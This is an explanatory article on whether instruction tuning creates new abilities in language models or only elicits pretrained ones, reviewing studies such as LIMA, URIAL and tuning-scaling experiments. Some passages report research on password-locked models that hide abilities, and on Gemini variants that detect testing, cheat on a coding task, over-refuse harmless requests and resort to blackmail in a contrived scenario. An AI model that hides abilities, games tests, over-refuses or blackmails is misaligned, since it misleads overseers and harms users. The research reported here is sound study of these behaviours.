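# Does instruction tuning change what a language model can do, or only how it behaves?

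## Base models, instruction-tuned models and the two meanings of “latent”

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast amount of text, including web pages, academic papers and computer code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model further to answer requests, and release the result as an instruct model, the kind of model behind a chat assistant. All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which uses pairs of requests and good responses.

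The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model often get very different scores on the same test, and researchers disagree about what the difference means. Instruction tuning may give the model new abilities, or it may only change how the model shows abilities it already had. The answer matters for forecasting large models' scores from those of small ones, and for judging from a test what a model could do if someone tried harder to elicit its abilities.

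### How a base model becomes an instruct model

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, training lowers this quantity, called the loss:

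L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Each term is zero if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for two open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, including a good deal of mathematics, code and question answering, and then another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents.

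The 100-billion-token stage is an example of midtraining, which makes it harder to define a base model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training, and notes that the data often includes text in the form of instructions. Olmo 3's developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning in theirs to prepare the model for post-training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the training of frontier models now includes such a stage, and its effect persists through later training. After identical instruction tuning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with 500 billion tokens of midtraining and 60.7 without it. A recent base model may therefore have already trained on requests and answers, and comparing it with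 its instruct version doesn't measure what it learned from them.

Instruction tuning itself begins with a collection of requests, each with a response worth imitating. The developer turns each pair into one string by means of a chat template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker for the end. The string then goes through the same next-token training as any pretraining document, with one usual change. As *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes it out, the loss counts only the tokens that belong to the response, Y:

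L = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed only over those tⱼ in Y

A training example might pair the request “What is the capital of France?” with the response “The capital of France is Paris.” The model is trained to predict the answer and then, normally, the end marker, which is how it learns to stop. The question is part of the context for every prediction, but the model is not trained to predict the question itself.

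Some researchers depart from the usual practice of computing the loss only on the response. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also includes the request in the loss and leaves out only the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) weights the request and the response separately, so the usual practice is the special case where the request has weight 0 and the response has weight 1.

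The adjustments are small. The online RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, for an earlier model, OLMo 2. It peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and at 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning, a thirtieth as much. In the chapter's exercise with a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers before tuning. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. The answers follow the style of the examples. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, points out that a dataset full of concise answers tends to yield a concise model. He also warns that a model can perform poorly when its user applies a different template from the one used in tuning.

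Few developers stop at instruction tuning. In preference training, they show the model a better and a worse response to the same request and train it to make the better one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI combined divide their computing. From early 2024 to late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

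Scores can rise a lot during those later stages. On a test of competition mathematics called MATH, Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 74.4 after instruction tuning, 86.6 after DPO and 93.4 after reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME 2024, the same three versions scored 12.7, 35.2 and 67.8. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, they stayed within three points of one another. Comparing only the base model with the final release could therefore credit instruction tuning with 19 points on MATH that came from later training. The base model's published MATH score of 43.8 can't simply be subtracted from these scores, because it comes from a different suite of tests.

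A better comparison needs a checkpoint from each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses three base models whose developers released these checkpoints: OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 3 7B. OLMo 3 7B also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning. For most other models, the difference between the base and instruct versions reflects all of post-training, so it cannot show how much instruction tuning contributed.

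### One question put three ways

The RLHF Book also illustrates the change in behaviour with a simple example. A base model given only the text “What is the capital of France?” may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering. That is a reasonable prediction, because such questions often appear in lists of similar ones.

If two solved examples come before the question, the prompt becomes “Question: What is the capital of Spain? Answer: Madrid. Question: What is the capital of Japan? Answer: Tokyo. Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:” and the likely continuation is “Paris”. Neither example mentions France, so the base model must have picked up the fact in pretraining, and the examples only made “Paris” the natural next word. Including solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting. A prompt with two examples is two-shot, and a prompt with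 none is zero-shot.

The instruct version needs no examples. The user's software places the question between the template's markers, and the model answers, "The capital of France is Paris."

Harder questions often call for a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps the model writes before its final answer. Suppose a shop has three boxes of twelve eggs, five eggs break, and the question is how many are left. A model using a chain of thought writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31 before answering 31. The written steps help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the answer. The solved examples in a few-shot prompt can include such steps, and many instruct models write them without being asked.

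Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. Methods include solved examples, chains of thought, repeated attempts and brief extra training.

### Benchmarks and model families

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Some rules score the text that the model writes. Others use the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), for example, scores the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro by taking the answer letter with the highest probability. Testers also fix the prompt, including the number of solved examples, so that they can compare models. The table gives the numbers that the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists for base models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

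| Benchmark | What it tests | Solved examples for Qwen2.5 base models |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | 4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge across many subjects, by multiple choice | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 5 |
| BBH | Puzzles in logic and language | 3 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense: choosing how an everyday scene continues | 10 |
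| IFEval | Instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a set number of times | – |

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer made with the same recipe, such as Llama 3 from Meta. Analysts differ on whether base and instruct versions belong to the same family. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) predicts benchmark scores from a model's size and amount of training data. Its dataset has 30 families if the two versions are counted together and 53 if they are counted separately.

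### Latent skill and latent capability

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word “latent”, which means one thing in statistics and another in AI safety research.

In statistics, a latent variable is one that nobody measures directly. For example, pupils who do well on one arithmetic test tend to do well on the next, and a statistician can summarise this pattern by giving each pupil a single number for arithmetic. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained much of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A latent skill in this sense is a factor that summarises the scores models obtained under the conditions in which they were tested.

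In safety research, a latent capability is something a model could do under better conditions, whether or not it does so by default. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, start from the problem that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, which is dangerous when a test is meant to show whether the model is safe. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes different kinds of prompting, steering and fine-tuning as exposing different fractions of a model's latent behaviour. Burnell and colleagues also use the term “latent capabilities” for their statistical factors, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse.

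Some notation does help. Write S(m, b, c) for the score of model m on benchmark b under conditions c, where c includes the format of the prompt, the number of solved examples, the number of attempts and any extra training. To estimate a latent skill, an analyst fixes the conditions for each benchmark and summarises the resulting scores across many benchmarks. The latent capability of m on b is a maximum:

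capability(m, b) = the highest S(m, b, c) for any c in C

Here C is the set of conditions that count as fair, and choosing it takes judgement. If C allowed unlimited further training, almost every ability would count as latent in almost every model, and the term would be useless. Researchers who use the term usually allow prompting, sampling and a small amount of training.

Suppose a base model scores 40 on bare questions and 70 when given solved examples. Its instruct version scores 70 on bare questions, and neither model does better under any other fair condition. A test that uses only bare questions shows a gain of 30 points, and if related benchmarks show the same pattern, the latent skill rises too. But the latent capability is 70 both before and after tuning.

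Real scores can move this far without any training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. Its average score was 0.0 with a template that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering, 23.8 with four solved examples, 26.5 with a template made for Qwen's mathematics models, and 38.2 with the bare question. An estimate of the model's mathematical skill would therefore depend heavily on the prompt, even though its weights and capability were the same throughout. That capability must be at least as high as the best of the four results.

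The bare question worked best, which is odd because base models are supposed to handle bare text badly. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had included question-and-answer pairs in its pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that each question was joined to its answer with no template between them, which would already make this base model close to an instruct model. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, applying a model's own chat template also reduced accuracy for all six models tested.

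Training can also change a model's score while leaving its ability intact. Greenblatt and Roger fine-tuned models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, these models score lower on ordinary tests, yet further fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability in full. Because the models were artificial, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary instruction tuning ever hides abilities this way, but it does show that a lower score after training is weak evidence that an ability is gone. Fine-tuning may be an unreliable way to recover hidden abilities when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it.

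Researchers take three positions on what instruction tuning does to capability, as opposed to scores. The first, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that pretraining teaches a model nearly all its knowledge and ability, and tuning mainly teaches format and style. The second is that tuning changes the abilities themselves, adding some and weakening or removing others. Third, people who fit statistical models to benchmark scores often treat the base and instruct versions as separate families, each with its own level of skill at a given size and amount of training data, without deciding what caused the difference.

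## The case that tuning only brings out what pretraining taught

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis and was the first to test it. The paper uses “alignment” to mean the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which is narrower than the word's usual sense in AI safety. The hypothesis is that a model's “knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining”, and that alignment teaches the model which of the many formats from its pretraining data to use with people.

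A base model can continue a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a patient reply to a beginner, because its training text contained all of them. According to the hypothesis, tuning makes the patient reply the default, but the model had already learned the knowledge in that reply during pretraining. This led Zhou and colleagues to the testable prediction that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model.

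### A thousand examples

The researchers tuned Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with responses, using no preference training or reinforcement learning. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts and a uniform style of response. The set had about 750,000 tokens; Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly eight million times as many.

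Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative because it started from the same base model. Alpaca was tuned on 52,000 examples, but the workers tended to prefer LIMA's responses.

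LIMA also coped with requests unlike its training examples. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 20 prompts whose format resembled no training example, and rated 45% of its responses excellent and 20% failures. For 50 prompts picked at random, the figures were 50% and 12%. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although its training set contained none, and adding 30 conversations made it much better at this. It seems unlikely that so few examples taught the model to converse from nothing.

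In a further experiment on a 7-billion-weight model, training on better responses and more varied prompts improved the output, while adding more examples of the same sort did little. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. These results fit the idea that examples specify a style, since a model should need only a limited number of examples to pick one up. But ChatGPT graded the output for general helpfulness, so a gain in arithmetic, for example, would hardly have affected the scores.

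Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, reached a similar conclusion by corrupting the training data. For some models, they reduced each task description to the form of the permitted answers. For others, they supplied worked examples with wrong answers. Both groups performed about as well as models tuned on the original data. With little training data, tuned models gave the exact answer on 43% of classification questions, while a random baseline scored 42.6% and the untuned model, Google's T5, scored about 30%. Most of the tuned models' improvement may therefore have come from learning to give answers in the right form.

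### Comparing models one token at a time

LIMA's success is indirect evidence, because it shows how little data tuning needs, not what tuning changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at the changes directly. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's probabilities.

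When the chat version of Llama-2 7B answered 1,000 prompts, the token it produced was also the base model's most likely one at 77.7% of positions, and among the base model's three most likely at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as “Thank”, “However”, “sorry” and “Remember”. In an answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on the name “Chihuahua” and on the animal's weight and length. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The base and tuned models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

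The last finding could also be explained by the text the base model is given. By the fiftieth token, it is continuing 49 tokens of a good answer that another model wrote. Agreement from there on shows that the base model can continue such an answer, but not that it would have started one. Agreement on 77.7% of tokens also leaves room for different answers. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token in about 45 places, and each of those choices could change the rest of the answer.

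In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the base model write the whole answer itself. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens before each question. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The example answers read like a commercial chatbot's. They take up the question, go through numbered points and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 then scored the model's answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. The table gives the average scores.

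| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, a prompt did slightly better than the developer's own tuning, without changing the weights. In one case, the prompt also recovered a fact that tuning seemed to have suppressed. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that it had become Meta, but the tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

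The examples' style accounts for much of the effect. With three plainly written examples instead of the restyled ones, Llama-2 7B scored only 3.18. Lin and colleagues also found their method weak on coding and mathematics, and they say tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents that act on a user's behalf.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found that instruction tuning added neither knowledge nor skills. When they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, the models learned little beyond how to open a response and which stylistic words to use. When they changed all the weights, the models' knowledge got worse. The LoRA result supports the hypothesis, but the loss of knowledge is hard to reconcile with it, because a change of format alone should not make a model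 lose knowledge.

A more serious correction concerns reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the token comparison and again found that instruct and base models increasingly agree as an answer proceeds. They then compared a 32-billion-weight reasoning model with a 1.5-billion-weight base model and its instruct version. The share of positions where the models disagreed fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose and stayed near 30%. The difference in size does not explain this, because a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model disagreed with the larger one far less often.

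The disputed tokens were again mostly small words, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the start of sentences. Li and colleagues call them stylistic but conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. In a chain of thought, "wait" often begins a check that changes the answer, so counting tokens can't separate differences in style from differences in reasoning. They also had the large model start each sentence and a small model finish it, with the large model writing more where the two kept disagreeing. On four difficult benchmarks, mostly mathematics, this kept 86 to 100% of the large model's performance.

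### Following instructions without instruction pairs

If a base model already connects requests with suitable responses, tuning should work even when the training data does not show the connection. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by tuning Llama-2 7B on LIMA's responses without the requests, leaving each user turn empty. This training could not teach the model that a recipe is the right reply to a request for a recipe.

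They used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges pairs of responses, to compare each model with a normally tuned version of the same base model. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The untuned Llama-2 7B won 2.4%, and the version tuned only on responses won 43.3%. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 4.7% and 43.7%. Some responses begin by restating the request, which could have taught the model how requests and responses relate, but removing most of the restatements barely changed the result.

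Hewitt and colleagues suggest an explanation in terms of probabilities. Take two requests from a dataset, with their responses, and ask whether the model satisfies

p(response | its own request) > p(other response | the same request)

The base version of Llama-2 7B gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. The base model still doesn't write the right response, because another continuation, such as a further question, is more probable than either. Training on responses of any kind makes helpful answers in general more probable, and the model's existing ranking then favors the right one.

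In the next experiment, the responses were unsuitable as well. After tuning only on poems, Llama-2 7B still wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and won 22.9% of comparisons. After tuning only on grade-school mathematics, it won 23.7%. But after tuning only on records of chess games, it won 2.1%, no better than the base model.

Finally, they left the base model's weights unchanged and multiplied its probability for each token by a factor set by three hand-written rules. The rules made the end marker more likely as the response grew longer, made repeated tokens less likely, and raised or lowered the probability of 15 fixed tokens, including "I" and "should". This method won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no knowledge of cooking or history, so anything correct in the answers came from the base model.

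These results would be less surprising if the pretraining text contained instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added any. Many newer base models do train on such data, so repeating the experiment on one of them would give weaker evidence. The 24% result is also well below 50%, so although very slight changes yield an assistant that follows instructions, ordinary tuning still yields a better one.

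### Ninety tuned models against their base models

The studies so far mostly relied on judges' opinions of open-ended answers. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, used tasks with known answers. They made 90 tuned models from three base models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The main tuning set had 20,000 examples from 37 tasks in FLAN, a collection of older datasets that Google researchers had rewritten as instructions. They tested whether a tuned model with no examples in its prompt does well on the same tasks that its base model does well on when given solved examples.

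They tested the models on 21 tasks. Ten test language understanding, including reading comprehension, common sense and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Five involve writing, such as translation and summaries. The other six are puzzles and word problems of kinds not found in the tuning data. The table shows some of the scores for Llama-2 13B, averaged over three tuning runs.

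| Task | Tuning data | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (natural language inference) | Included this task | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | Included this task | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | Included related tasks | 50 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | Nothing similar | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
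| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | Nothing similar | – | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Logical deduction | Nothing similar | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Nothing similar | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On GSM8K, the tuned model scores 50 points higher than the base model when both see only the question, but the base model overtakes it once its prompt contains solved examples. With examples, the base model also did slightly or clearly better than the tuned model on all six puzzles and word problems, and on a summarising task whose whole category the researchers had kept out of the tuning data. Tuning did not help where both models had little relevant knowledge. When the researchers translated the SocialIQA prompt into Scottish Gaelic, every version of Llama-2 13B fell to about chance.

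Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the tuned models' scores and those of the base models with examples, for all three base models. They use Spearman's coefficient, which compares the order of the tasks in two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two lists. A coefficient of 1 means the two orders are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The coefficient calculated from the published scores of Llama-2 13B is 0.68 over the 21 tasks and 0.92 without the four natural language inference tasks.

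Some of that agreement is an artefact of how the tasks are scored. Guessing gives a model 50 on a yes-or-no question and 14 on a question with seven options, and translation is scored on a different scale, so any two models will tend to score higher on the same tasks. The base model without examples scores near chance or below on almost everything, yet its scores still have a correlation of 0.46 with the tuned model's. For the base model with examples, the correlation is 0.66 after subtracting the chance level from both scores on the 16 tasks where the researchers list one. The correlation therefore remains, but 0.68 overstates what it shows about ability.

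The researchers also trained some models to write two solved examples of their own before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This raised the base model's GSM8K score from 0.7 to 52.0. In a smaller set of runs on natural language inference, the ordinary tuned models' scores correlated at 0.71 with those of base models given such examples, and at 0.78 with those of the models that wrote them. The correlation between the prompted base models and the example-writing models was 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

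The correlation supports the claim that the tasks on which a model does relatively well after tuning are mostly those on which it did relatively well before. It cannot show that tuning adds nothing. If a base model scores 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its tuned version scores 50, 70 and 90, ρ is 1 because the order is the same, even though every score has risen by 30 points. The case that pretraining sets a limit rests more on the individual scores, especially those on tasks unlike anything in the tuning data.

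Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and conclude that tuning leads to no fundamentally new capabilities. The SNLI scores are hard to reconcile with this. With solved examples, the base model scored only 4 points above chance, while the tuned model scored nearly 48 points above. Solved examples may be a poor way to bring out this skill, and another experiment gives that explanation some support. The researchers tuned Llama-2 13B on various sets of tasks and tested it on MNLI, a second inference dataset, where the base model with examples scores 41.5. Tuning on writing and other kinds of language understanding, with no inference tasks, gave 51.2. Adding a different inference dataset gave 56.5, and including MNLI itself gave 64.8. So the base model could already do at least some of what the examples failed to bring out. The rest of the gain came with tuning on inference tasks, which could be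 either learning or better elicitation. The researchers did not find the trend statistically significant.

The scope is also narrow. The 90 tuning runs share three base models from 2023, so they are not independent tests, and 20,000 examples is a small amount of tuning by current standards. The tuned Mistral 7B often added stray text or marked every option with an emoji, which made many of its scores hard to interpret.

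### What tuning does set

Tuning still matters under the hypothesis because it determines how a model behaves, and at Google it seems to do so thoroughly. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is in effect instruction tuning. The team then compared these models with the released ones, which had gone through every later stage, including reinforcement learning.

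The two sets of models behaved very similarly. The team measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, recognised that they were being tested, refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones and cheated on a programming task. The team also examined the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The result surprised the team, who warned against applying it to other companies' models. A commenter on *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* offered another explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may not be very good.

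This comparison shows that the later stages added little to these traits, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning and pretraining each contributed. The team partly separated the two in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's tuning data, collected responses from several models, and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each model's responses. The version trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. Both traits were largely absent from the version trained on the responses in Olmo's training data, which answered the same prompts, so the responses must have been the main cause.

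Very few examples were enough to produce some of these effects. The doubt about the year returned when the team trained on Gemini's responses to the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and Olmo's responses to the rest. Yet deleting those prompts from the full set of Gemini responses had almost no effect, so the remaining responses were also enough to produce the trait. Another trait, expressing distress after repeatedly being told an answer was wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the responses. It varied with the prompts and, apparently, with the pretrained model.

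These results hint that tuned behaviour depends on ability. Olmo almost never blackmailed anyone, but its written reasoning shows that it almost never noticed the opportunity, and the team think it was probably not capable enough to do so. The experiments measured behaviour rather than skill, so they cannot rule out that fine-tuning also taught Gemini new skills. The example responses also came from models that had already been post-trained, so fine-tuning can pass on habits that began in another model's reinforcement learning.

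### Being preferred in chat and solving problems

The main objection to this evidence is that judges can prefer an incorrect answer. LIMA's crowd-worker judgments, URIAL's GPT-4 scores and AlpacaEval all measure how good an answer seems to a judge, and a clear, courteous, well-organised answer can contain a wrong calculation. Style can affect even ratings of factual accuracy. In URIAL, restyling the examples in the prompt raised Llama-2 7B's factual accuracy rating from 3.56 to 4.16, although the model's weights, and therefore any facts stored in them, were unchanged.

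*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests the objection experimentally. The researchers tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either GSM8K or SubQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The specialised models did far better on their tasks than the LIMA model. A thousand well-chosen chat examples may be enough to make a pleasant assistant, but tuning on them does not make the base model as good at solving problems as it could be.

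A defender of the hypothesis can accept this. A thousand worked problems are still very few, and they may get the model to write out its steps, as solved examples in a prompt do. Llama-2 13B went from 0.7 to 58.2 on GSM8K without any tuning. "Format" would then have to include the form of a good solution as well as the tone of a helpful reply, and LIMA's examples would have taught the wrong format for mathematics.

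That reply makes the hypothesis untestable if it counts every gain from training on worked solutions as format. To keep the hypothesis testable, its defenders need to show that the base model can reach the tuned model's score under conditions that both sides accept as fair. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did this for mathematics problems and social reasoning, but not for natural language inference. However, their tuning set was small and contained nothing like GSM8K. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the tuning sets that yield better models tend to be much larger and to include kinds of reasoning chains that researchers think are rare in pretraining text.

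## The case that tuning adds some abilities and removes others

If tuning mainly teaches a model which format to use, more examples should stop helping once the model gets the format right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tests that prediction on tasks with checkable answers and finds that scores keep rising well past that point. Other researchers have found many questions that a model answers correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards. Both results suggest that tuning changes the model's abilities, though defenders of the hypothesis have replies to both.

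### Scores that keep rising with more examples

In their paper, Mohit Raghavendra, Vaskar Nath and Sean Hendryx started from base models in the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. For each task they tuned separate copies on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier where the training set was smaller. The tasks included GSM8K, which has 7,500 training problems; a coding test; and SubQA, whose questions need two facts in turn. One question asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. To answer it, the model has to identify her as Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol.

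The scores follow a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the percentage of correct answers, D is the number of tuning examples, and a and b are constants the researchers fitted for each model and task. A tenfold increase in D multiplies P by 10^(1/b), so P grows faster when b is smaller. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted curve gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. The table uses the published constants to show how much a tenfold increase in examples raises the score, as a percentage of the earlier score.

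| Base model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Multi-step questions (SubQA) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 34% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 35% | 14% |
| Llama-2 7B | 52% | 28% | 38% |

The GSM8K questions might have leaked into the pretraining data, so the researchers also tested on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems. Scores on GSM1k rose similarly.

A defender can point out that every model took these tests without solved examples in the prompt, so a few-shot prompt would probably have achieved part of the rise over the first hundred tuning examples. The rise from 1,000 examples to 7,500 is harder to explain that way, since 1,000 solutions should be plenty to show what a solution looks like. Defenders can also point out that the curves never cross. Tuning raised the scores, but the model that was better at a task after pretraining stayed better at it however much tuning the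 models received.

In the same paper, Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems. On SubQA, the scores were 21% and 36%. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper. On the GSM8K questions, it chose the chat model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. Evidently, a judge can very strongly favor presentation over correctness.

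### Errors of style and errors of reasoning

Rising scores alone don't show what improved, so the researchers looked at the mistakes. Their GSM8K training solutions all break the problem into smaller questions, answer each, and put the final number after a fixed marker. The researchers collected wrong answers from the base version of Llama-3 8B and from copies tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o then checked each wrong answer for departures from the training layout, faulty reasoning and faulty arithmetic. One answer could have all three faults.

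Layout errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. SubQA showed the same pattern for layout and reasoning. The hypothesis's claim about style therefore holds up well, since a model learns a layout from very few examples. But learning a layout can't explain the later improvement.

The researchers also report that the number of reasoning errors tracks the total number of errors, with an r² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for SubQA, where 1 is a perfect fit. For layout errors the figures are 0.93 and 0.83. These correlations add little to the raw counts, which are better evidence. Once a model follows the layout, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic, so the two counts have to move together. The correlations also appear to rest on just four versions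 of the model.

Fewer reasoning errors could still mean that the model applies an existing skill more reliably. Raghavendra nearly concedes this in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, a later summary of more than 2,000 tuning runs. The summary reports that a small amount of tuning gets the model to reason in steps, though not always correctly, and that further examples bring gains that are small relative to the resources they require. Raghavendra adds that many of a base model's capabilities are hidden and hard to use, which makes it difficult to say whether the model had learned them in the first place.

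### Facts from after pretraining

Knowledge is easier to test than skill, because a model cannot have learned about an event before it happened. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx collected 100 news items from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each item, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a copy they had first tuned on multi-step questions about older facts.

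Tuning the base model on the direct questions and answers raised its score on those questions from 8% to 65%. The gain came from memorisation, but of facts that pretraining could not have supplied. This does little to weaken the hypothesis, which is only that pretraining supplies “almost” all of a model's knowledge.

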